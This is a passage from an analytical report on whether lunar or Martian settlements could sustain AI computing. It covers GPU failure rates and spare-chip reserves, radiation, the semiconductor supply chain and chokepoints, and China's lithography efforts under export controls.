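Starcloud's satellite, which carries a single H100, is at the first level. Metzger and colleagues describe how a lunar industry might reach the others. In its third generation, robots would make circuit boards, cases and simple components on the Moon, but every chip would come from Earth. The target for this stage is still to make 90 per cent of the electronics locally, so even a percentage for electronics alone can hide complete dependence on imported chips. The fifth generation would make its own chips, less dense than Earth's, using basic lithography machines that contain imported chips. The industry would match Earth's best chips and chipmaking machines only in generations beyond the six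 in their model.

Reaching the third level would greatly improve a settlement's chances of survival, because pumps, power converters and many robots can run on simple chips. It would improve the settlement's position in AI much less. The settlement's independence would be temporary if its chip line relied on imported tools and supplies. A settlement that could make those supplies itself would be safer than one with a better chip line and a warehouse of imported parts.

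The fourth level requires full closure for everything that goes into frontier compute. *Are self replicating machines feasible* similarly requires a self-copying factory to make every component of itself and all the tools needed to make those components. In chipmaking, those tools include the machines that print the patterns and the machines that make the parts for them.

A settlement could also drop below the fourth level without losing any of its abilities, because a fab that made the same leading chip every year would soon be making an outdated one. To stay at that level, it would need engineers, human or artificial, who could design new chips and tools about as fast as their competitors on Earth.

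## How long could a settlement run on chips it had already imported?

After a cut-off, a settlement that could not make frontier chips would have to rely on those it had already imported. Most AI chips on Earth are graphics processing units (GPUs), and records from large computers suggest that these last much longer than the three years that sceptics about the AI industry often give as the maximum for a busy GPU. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the sceptics' claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed architect at Google. With a modest store of spares, a settlement could probably keep most of its computing power for ten years, although it would fall far behind Earth in that time.

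### How often AI processors fail

The most quoted figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside each processor. Together these come to about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs:

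(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.09

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) distinguishes interruptions from permanent chip failures. Most memory errors go away when the GPU switches to a spare row of memory and the job restarts. On Delta, a research computer in Illinois, operators physically replaced only six GPUs. Zeoli gives annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for A100s, an older Nvidia model, and 0.82 per cent for H100s. The H100 figure is based on two replacements, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

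Meta has since published data from a run on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, processor and memory faults affected about 3 in every 100 GPUs a year. The paper also expects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which implies nearly three times as many interruptions per GPU as in the smaller run.

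Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in the newer run, causing 23 per cent of them, while faulty processors caused 7 per cent. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse on Delta's older GPUs, where memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. The difference is partly because Meta had already fixed many of its processor faults.

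IBM has reported hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). That figure probably includes many failures of parts other than processors. Many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, which a settlement would lose in a cut-off.

One of the longest records comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had 18,688 GPUs and ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) found that the GPUs' reliability depended strongly on cooling. From the survival curves for the best-cooled third of each cabinet, Goedecke reads that over 90 per cent of the GPUs nearest the cold air survived six years, a loss of less than 2 per cent a year. Just over 60 per cent of those farthest from it survived, a loss of about 8 per cent a year. Titan's operators also had to rework the GPU assemblies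 twice and the circuit boards once, and a settlement might not have the equipment for that.

### How a fleet would shrink

These records suggest three annual loss rates to try. One per cent is close to Delta's replacement rate. The other two assume that every GPU fault permanently disabled a GPU, which gives 3 per cent for Meta's newer run and 9 per cent for the Llama 3 run. If a settlement loses a fraction r of its working GPUs each year and replaces none, a fraction (1 − r)ᵗ remains after t years.

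| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 15 years | Spares needed to stay at full strength for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 95% | 90% | 86% | 10 per 100 GPUs |
| **3%** | 86% | 74% | 63% | 30 per 100 GPUs |
| **9%** | 62% | 39% | 24% | 94 per 100 GPUs |

At a loss rate of 3 per cent a year, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs loses 3,000 in the first year and about 2,300 in the tenth, because fewer are left to fail. A workshop that repaired two out of three failed GPUs would cut a loss rate of 9 per cent to 3 per cent.

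A settlement could also install its spares at the start. If it needed 100 GPUs and ran 130, it would still have 96 after ten years at the 3 per cent rate, with more computing power than it needed for most of that time. But it would need extra power and cooling.

Chance matters much less here than for the 20 machines in Turyshev's spare-parts example. With 30,000 expected failures, bad luck would rarely add more than about 500. Shared defects are a greater danger. In Meta's newer run, a bug in the drives' built-in software left some unable to store new data.

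The 15-year column is the least certain, because its figures are based on the assumption that old chips fail no faster than young ones, and nobody has run a modern AI chip for 15 years. Google Cloud's P100 GPUs still worked when it retired them in September 2026, nine years after their launch.

A dead GPU also makes the GPUs linked to it less useful. Nvidia sells racks in which 72 GPUs work as one group, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) explains that a single failure reduces what the whole group can do. At a 3 per cent annual loss rate, only 11 per cent of these racks would still have all 72 GPUs working after a year. On Earth, technicians swap in a new part within days. A settlement with a workshop could move its surviving GPUs into fewer, complete racks.

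A single AI1 satellite would draw about as much power as one of these racks, but nobody could easily move its GPUs to another satellite. Every replacement in orbit would need a launch, a docking or a robotic servicing mission, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. An orbital fleet would therefore have to carry its spares from the start.

Better software can make up for many dead chips. When one GPU fails, training usually stops across the whole cluster, and Salpekar and colleagues found that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend 44 per cent of its time on useful training. Their method restarts only the affected part of the cluster, which raises the figure to 80 per cent. That gain is larger than the loss from ten years of chip failures at 3 per cent a year. Earth could send the software by radio.

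### Radiation and heat

Radiation harms chips in two ways. Over the years, it degrades a chip by building up electric charge in its insulating layers. A single particle can also flip a bit in a memory cell or disturb a calculation, usually without lasting damage. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.

For Project Suncatcher, Google tested its Trillium processor and the accompanying server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate that a chip in the planned low orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads. All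 the other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose any chip received, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures.

At 150 rads a year, the memory would reach 2,000 rads after about 13 years. A chip in a settlement might respond differently because it would absorb the dose much more slowly than under the beam, which could deliver nearly seven years' dose in a minute.

Silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without warning, occurred about once every 17 rads, which would mean about nine a year for each chip in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this acceptable for running a model, since it would spoil about one answer in three million, but they leave open how it would affect training. A fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 100 silent errors an hour, and in training one chip's mistake can spread to the others. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions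 caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

Radiation-hardened chips would make fewer errors than ordinary AI chips, but they are slower and several generations behind, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends using them only for functions that need that reliability. Ordinary AI chips would do the rest, with error-correcting memory, duplicate calculations and frequent saving of progress to limit the effect of errors.

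Chips on the Moon or Mars would receive a lower total radiation dose than chips in Google's orbit, because satellites in low orbit regularly fly through protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 12 rads a year on the Moon, and NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 8 on Mars.

| Site | Approximate dose per year | Time to reach 2,000 rads | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
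| **Low orbit, shielded** | 150 rads | 13 years | Very difficult |
| **Lunar surface** | 12 rads, plus solar storms | Over a century | Possible with a workshop |
| **Martian surface** | 8 rads, plus weaker storms | Over two centuries | Possible with a workshop |
| **Under a few metres of regolith** | Close to zero | Not a practical limit | Possible with a workshop |

A severe solar storm could give an exposed lunar computer several years' worth of radiation within days. Heavy nuclei are also more common beyond Earth's magnetic field, and they cause more errors per rad than the protons in Google's beam. Burying the computers would largely solve both problems, so radiation would probably not determine how long a fleet lasted on the Moon or Mars.

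Heat might shorten the chips' lives. In a vacuum, computers can lose heat only by radiating it, and according to The Next Web, shedding one megawatt at 20°C takes about 1,200 square metres of radiator. Running the radiator at 60°C would cut its area by about 40 per cent, but the chips would run hotter, and the hotter GPUs in the Titan supercomputer failed sooner. A settlement that expected a cut-off would have good reason to build oversized radiators to keep its chips cooler.

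### The weight of a reserve

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has doubts about data centres in space because server racks are "heavy" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman pushes back against Elon Musk’s space data*). Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes, draws about 120 kilowatts and holds 72 GPUs. One gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 of these racks and 600,000 GPUs. The racks alone would weigh about 11,300 tonnes, or 113 Starship loads of 100 tonnes each.

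Computers built for space could be lighter than Nvidia's racks. SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne implies that a gigawatt of complete satellites would weigh 14,300 tonnes, including their solar panels and radiators. If the computers weighed as much as Nvidia's racks, too little of that mass would be left for the panels and radiators.

The processors and their memory are a small part of the load. 600,000 GPUs would weigh 720 tonnes if each weighed 1.2 kilograms, as an H100 card does. Without the circuit board and heat sink, a processor and its HBM probably weigh less than 200 grams, so the total would be under 120 tonnes. The silicon alone would weigh about 3 tonnes.

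A ten-year reserve is therefore easy to ship. To keep a gigawatt running at a 3 per cent loss rate, a settlement would need about 183,000 spare GPUs, which as cards would weigh 220 tonnes and fill three Starships. At 9 per cent, the reserve would weigh 680 tonnes and fill seven. If the settlement could solder processors onto its own boards, it would need only one or two flights. Storing complete racks instead would take 35 flights at the lower loss rate and 107 at the higher.

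These figures leave out the tanker flights that would refuel each Starship in orbit on its way to the Moon or Mars. They also leave out spare drives, cables, switches, pumps and power supplies. Even if those parts doubled the reserve's weight, it would be small compared with the original delivery.

Price is a bigger obstacle. At $25,000 each, 183,000 GPUs would cost about $4.6 billion, and newer models would soon outclass them. A company worried only about ordinary failures might buy fewer and rely on later deliveries. If a company were preparing for an embargo, governments on Earth would have little time to react, because a decade's supply could leave in a few flights.

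### Launch windows to Mars

A ship can leave for the Moon in almost any week and arrive within days. Ships can leave for Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are suitably aligned, and the trip usually takes six to nine months. After the window at the end of 2026, the next two are around the end of 2028 and in early 2031.

A Martian settlement would thus need a large reserve even if there were no risk of an embargo. To survive the loss of one delivery, it would need 52 months of supplies after each arrival, or about 13 spares for every 100 GPUs at a loss rate of 3 per cent a year. With that reserve, the settlement could last over four years if a cut-off began just after a delivery, and a little over two years if it began just before the next one was due. A lunar settlement could keep much smaller stocks, but an embargo might then hurt it within months.

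### Keeping up with Earth

Growth on Earth would reduce a settlement's share of the world's AI compute far more than chip failures would. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 119 times larger after five years. A settlement that imported no more chips and lost none would then have 0.84 per cent of its original share, and one that lost 3 per cent of its chips a year would have 0.72 per cent. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the two figures would be 13 and 11 per cent. Spare parts would do little to preserve the settlement's share in either case.

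The fleet could still become more capable, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over five years, the requirement would fall about 180-fold at the eight-month rate and about 20-fold at the 14-month rate.

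If a settlement began with 100,000 H100s and lost 3 per cent of them a year, after five years it would need about 169 days to repeat the Grok 4 training run without new algorithms, up from 145 at the start. If algorithms improved at the slower rate, it could by then train an equally capable model in about nine days, or in about one day at the central rate. Developers on Earth would have the same algorithms and far more chips, so the settlement's models would improve but fall further behind Earth's.

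Those gains are uncertain. Some improvements help most in very large training runs, and new methods may suit new hardware better. The H100, for example, has no circuits for the four-bit arithmetic that later Nvidia chips use to run models faster. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so a settlement would need to use some of its compute to research its own.

A settlement might not need to train its own models. Anyone on Earth could still transmit a model with public weights after shipments were cut off. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. NASA's Psyche spacecraft has sent test data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits a second from farther away than Mars often is. A link to Mars at that speed would deliver the model in under four days. Chinese companies already publish strong models with public weights, so even a settlement with no researchers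 could keep upgrading its AI.

### What a cut-off would do over time

At first, a cut-off would only stop the settlement's stock of chips from growing. Operators would start saving spares and perhaps run the chips cooler to make them last.

In the next few years, problems would probably come from cheap, short-lived parts such as seals, filters, pumps and drives. The settlement could keep running only until one essential stock ran out, however many GPUs it had in store. Many of these parts are also the easiest for a local workshop to make.

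At the two lower loss rates, 74 to 90 per cent of the original GPUs would still work after ten years, even without spares. After 30 years, 40 to 74 per cent would still work if chips did not age, but they surely would age, and no records show how fast. By then, a settlement might keep its remaining processors for essential work, such as running life support and robots.

HBM would probably be the hardest input to do without. It caused the most interruptions in Meta's newer run and was the first part to behave abnormally in Google's beam test. Manufacturers fix it permanently into the same package as the processor, so the settlement can lose both to a memory fault that the chip cannot work around. A workshop that could make every pump, cable and circuit board still could not replace the HBM.

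## What does it take to make a leading AI chip, and has any country done it alone?

No single country has the whole industry needed to make a leading AI processor and the high-bandwidth memory beside it, which a settlement's workshop could not replace. Nvidia designs its best chips in the United States. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using Dutch machines with German mirrors and Japanese chemicals, and joins them to memory mostly from South Korea. China has tried harder than any other country to do all of this at home, but after seven years of tightening export controls it still cannot.

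### From quartz to a finished accelerator

Chipmaking starts with quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces heat it with carbon to about 2,000°C. The carbon removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 per cent pure, which is good enough for alloys but much too impure for chips. Chemical plants then turn the silicon into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32°C. They distil it repeatedly and break down the vapour on hot rods to recover solid silicon with no more than one foreign atom in a billion.

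Wafer makers melt this silicon in a crucible at a little over 1,400°C, then dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull it up. The silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic arrangement and forms a single crystal 300 millimetres across and up to two metres long. Saws cut the crystal into wafers, discs less than a millimetre thick. The crucible must be extremely pure too, and most of the quartz suitable for its inner surface comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine, in North Carolina.

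A fab builds the circuit on the wafer layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle for each one. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern from a mask onto the resist, and a developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. Plasma then etches the film where the resist is gone. To make transistors, implanters also dope the silicon, firing in atoms such as boron or phosphorus to change how it conducts. Between these operations, other machines clean, polish, heat and measure the wafer. A leading chip goes through more than a thousand steps, which usually take over three months.

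The fab then tests every chip on the wafer and saws the wafer into pieces called dies. A processor die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Memory companies make the HBM in their own fabs by stacking thin memory dies and wiring them together vertically. The processors and the stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon, whose thousands of tiny copper wires carry data between them.

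Even TSMC, the most experienced company, took more than four years to set up its first fab in Arizona. It announced the fab in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. It budgeted $40 billion for that fab and a second one beside it. A large fab draws between one and several hundred megawatts and can use about 38,000 tonnes of water a day, which it must purify until almost nothing is dissolved in it. If it recycled 98 per cent of that water, it would still lose 760 tonnes a day, while the settlement in Turyshev's recycling example used 4 tonnes a day.

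### How an EUV machine works

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer details. Most lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the best of these work at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print chips with it.

The machine makes this light from molten tin. A nozzle releases 50,000 tiny droplets a second into a vacuum chamber. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 200,000°C. The plasma gives off EUV light, which a large curved mirror gathers into a beam.

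Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70 per cent of the light that hits it. The mask, which carries the circuit pattern, is also a mirror. Further mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer. After eleven reflections only about 2 per cent of the light remains (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), so a machine with a weak light source would print wafers too slowly to be worth running.

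ASML's most advanced machines weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and an EUV machine costs around $250 million. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Some of these suppliers are as hard to replace as ASML. A subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months each, and sells its EUV parts only to ASML. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers.

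ASML had a working prototype of its EUV machine in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with these machines came out in 2019. In between, its engineers tried xenon as the source of the plasma before settling on tin. ASML bought Cymer, the American company that made its light sources. TSMC, Intel and Samsung, all ASML customers, invested in ASML to keep the work going. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but never produced a commercial machine.

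### The other chokepoints

EUV machines get the most attention, but a fab would also stop without several other products that only a few companies make.

| Product | What it is for | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| **EUV photoresist** | Captures the pattern on the wafer | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) |
| **EUV mask blanks** | Become the masks that carry the pattern | Hoya and AGC (Japan) |
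| **EUV mask inspection** | Finds flaws that would repeat on every chip | Lasertec (Japan) |
| **Wafer inspection** | Finds defects during production | KLA (United States), Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |
| **Deposition and etching machines** | Add and remove thin films | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| **Special gases** | Feed deposition, etching and DUV lasers | Linde, Air Liquide, Merck, and Japanese and Korean specialists |
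| **HBM** | Supplies data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

Buyers could replace some of these products faster than others. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half of the purified neon that the chip industry used in its DUV lasers. When the Russian invasion stopped production there, fabs kept making chips by drawing on their stocks, recycling more neon and buying it elsewhere. Neon is an element that any large air-separation plant can collect. A photoresist is harder to replace because its recipe is secret and a fab tunes its whole process around it, so changing supplier can mean months of testing.

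A country that controls one chokepoint can still depend on others for the rest of the supply chain. Europe has ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, yet the EU had only about 10 per cent of the world chip market in 2020. King (2025), in the EU research article *Powering tomorrow*, names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies able to make 3 nm chips, and none of them is European. (Names such as 3 nm and 28 nm refer to process nodes, or generations of chipmaking. Smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips.) The United States is closest to having the full range, with leading designers, toolmakers, a memory company and several advanced fabs, but it still imports its EUV machines and much of its photoresist.

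### Yield and experience

A fab's yield is the share of its chips that work. With a thousand steps, each has to be almost perfect. If each step independently spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37 per cent would survive. For 90 per cent to survive, each step could spoil no more than one in ten thousand.

Large chips suffer most, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

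Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C and two of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. With one serious defect in every five square centimetres, an illustrative figure, the yield would be 26 per cent for the larger die and 45 per cent for the smaller. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged part, but that also costs performance.

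Engineers raise yields by finding the causes of defects, and much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. A faint flaw in a finished wafer might come from the lithography machine, a bad batch of resist, a worn seal in an etcher or an interaction among all three. Someone who has seen a similar flaw before may find the cause in an afternoon, while a newcomer with the same manuals could spend weeks. Toolmakers depend on this knowledge too. ASML's engineers learned what to fix from wafers made in real production, and AI Futures Project and The Substrate quote the TSMC director in charge of EUV describing ASML and TSMC as "one team".

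Tacit knowledge can be transferred, but mostly by moving the people who have it. In 2023 TSMC delayed its Arizona fab because it could not find enough local workers who knew how to install the equipment, so it sent technicians from Taiwan. It had already sent hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. Early yields in Arizona were about as good as at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, became a serious competitor after hiring Liang Mong Song, formerly of TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers who came with him.

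### China under export controls

China wanted its own chip industry long before these restrictions. It founded the lithography company SMEE in 2002. Controls then cut off one foreign source after another.

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| **2018–2019** | The United States presses the Netherlands to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China; ASML has never sold one there |
| **May 2019** | The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply it |
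| **2020** | New US rules stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei |
| **October 2022** | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and the tools for making them |
| **2023–2024** | The Netherlands and Japan restrict more chipmaking tools, including advanced DUV machines |
| **December 2024** | The United States restricts HBM |
| **April 2026** | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act, which would also ban servicing of DUV machines at leading Chinese companies; it is still a bill |

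China reached 7 nm anyway, using imported machines. It bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. According to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American think tank CSIS, its 7 nm chips were made on ASML machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the restrictions. The best DUV machines use "immersion" lithography, which keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Even so, a single exposure is good only for about the 28 nm node. SMIC gets finer patterns by multipatterning, which means printing part of a layer and then printing the rest in the gaps. Each extra exposure adds steps, time and another chance of misalignment.

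SMIC's densest mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC probably can't get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade without EUV.

### China's own lithography machines

China is now making its own immersion DUV machines, as The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026. Their manufacturer, Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), while ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. The first five are for trials on production lines. ASML's current flagship prints 330 wafers an hour, and Aishengna has published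 no comparable figure. Many critical components still come from Japan, and their late delivery limited how many machines Aishengna could build.

Other Chinese toolmakers have done much better. Chinese companies supplied 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share was over 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, 25 per cent in measurement and only 18 per cent in lithography, where they mostly sold machines for older chips and for packaging. In March 2026, the co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other chip companies jointly called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

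China also has a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The team includes former ASML engineers, at least some of whom work under false names, and two people who knew the project told Reuters that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Some parts come from old ASML machines or from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and others come from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them while cameras record their work. The team has still struggled to match Zeiss's mirrors. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

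The light source also needs work. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source. The company says that 90 per cent of the source's components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Korean specialists doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years and suspect that some announcements are meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that its controls are pointless (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

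AI Futures Project and The Substrate base their forecast for China on how long ASML and its partners took to do the same work. One method uses the 23 years between the industry's first EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. It gives 2038 if China's effort began in 2015, and 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. The other method treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial use, and gives 2037 to 2039. For immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, the two methods give dates from 2032 to 2038.

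The EUV part of the forecast rests on only one precedent, ASML's. China has the advantage of knowing which design worked, but its suppliers are less advanced than ASML's were at the start. Chinese companies make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist the country uses even for some older DUV machines, and they have hardly begun work on resist for EUV. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and expects fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The two EUV forecasts may be compatible, because ASML's machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

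### Memory and output in 2026

HBM currently limits China's output of AI chips more than lithography does. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 restrictions, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started the year with very little HBM production and is now expanding it quickly.

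Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of these are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. About 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Total output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

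Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together worth 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than the world's largest site had in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, which implies about 2.4 times as much power per unit of compute as at Colossus 2. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so foreign factories probably supplied much of Horinger's capacity.

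Chinese developers are nevertheless doing serious work on these chips. The AI company DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips but had to go back to Nvidia, even with help from Huawei engineers. In December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. DeepSeek says the system is already handling substantial commercial traffic (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). In a two-hour sample, the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and wrote about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second, though it had already processed and stored most of the input. Huawei also says it completed the main training run of a model with 505 billion weights entirely on Ascend 910B chips (Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026)).

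### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

The main evidence that export controls delayed China by years is its low chip output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Sources inside China's programme told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed it for years. Imports would close much of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

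People who think the controls backfired point to how Chinese companies now behave. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes how Huawei's Entity Listing first showed many technology companies that a foreign supplier could disappear overnight. Before the controls, Chinese fabs had little use for Chinese lithography machines, because ASML's were better in every way. Now the government requires new fab capacity to get at least half its equipment from Chinese makers. DeepSeek's engineers are improving Huawei's software, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

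Both accounts can be true. The Chinese state had pursued self-sufficiency for two decades before the controls, but the controls turned its fabs and AI developers into paying customers for inferior domestic products, which they helped to improve. So far the delay is by far the larger effect, because China has lost access to most of the compute it would have bought and its domestic industry has replaced only a small part of it. If Chinese EUV machines reach commercial use in the late 2030s, the delay will have lasted nearly twenty years, but the Netherlands will have lost a chokepoint that it might have kept by selling to China.

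### What carries over to a settlement

China replaced imported etching and deposition machines long before lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a settlement would probably also find lithography and HBM hardest. Chinese suppliers account for 35 per cent of the country's equipment purchases, but that share is a poor measure of independence. Closure by mass, the fraction of a settlement's goods by mass that it makes itself, is a poor measure for the same purpose.

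Its operators would probably also go on importing for as long as they could, as Chinese chipmakers did with ASML's machines.

A settlement would learn more slowly because it would make fewer chips. Suppose it wanted 100,000 GPUs a year, each with two large processor dies. At 60 dies per wafer and a 50 per cent yield, it would need about 6,700 wafers. TSMC originally planned to process that many every ten days at its first Arizona fab. The settlement's engineers would have far fewer flawed wafers to learn from, and the fab's expensive machines would stand idle most of the time.

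A settlement would lack most of China's advantages. China has 1.4 billion people, a complete chemical and machine-tool industry, thousands of engineers with foreign training and a large fleet of ASML machines already installed. Its companies can buy used parts at auction, hire middlemen to hide who is buying, and smuggle memory chips across a border. A settlement could receive stolen designs by radio, but every physical part would have to arrive on a rocket. If China needs two decades to copy an EUV machine even with these advantages, a settlement of a few thousand people working the same way would need much longer.

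A settlement might have the advantage of being able to buy the machines before anyone tried to stop it. A 180-ton EUV machine would fill two Starships. At SpaceX's target of $185 a kilogram, carrying it to orbit would add about $33 million to its $250 million price, although the trip to the Moon or Mars would cost more. Keeping it running would be harder. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to ban servicing because every advanced chip that China makes depends on ASML machines already in its fabs. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing for such a ban with independent engineers and grey-market parts. A fab on Mars could consult engineers on Earth by radio, but it might have to wait more than two years for a part that it could not make.

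## What have experiments in orbit shown about making semiconductors?

Nobody has made a computer chip in space. Since 1973, experiments in orbit have produced small semiconductor crystals and thin films, the materials that chips start from. Many had fewer flaws than comparison samples from Earth, and several companies now hope to sell such crystals to chipmakers on the ground. That could become a good business, but it would do little to help a settlement make its own processors.

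### Why crystals can grow better in orbit

In a perfect crystal, the atoms repeat in one regular pattern throughout. Manufacturers cut wafers from such a crystal and often add a thin film that continues its pattern, a process called epitaxy, before a fab builds circuits on the wafers. Researchers have experimented with growing the crystals and films in orbit, but have left the circuits to laboratories on Earth.

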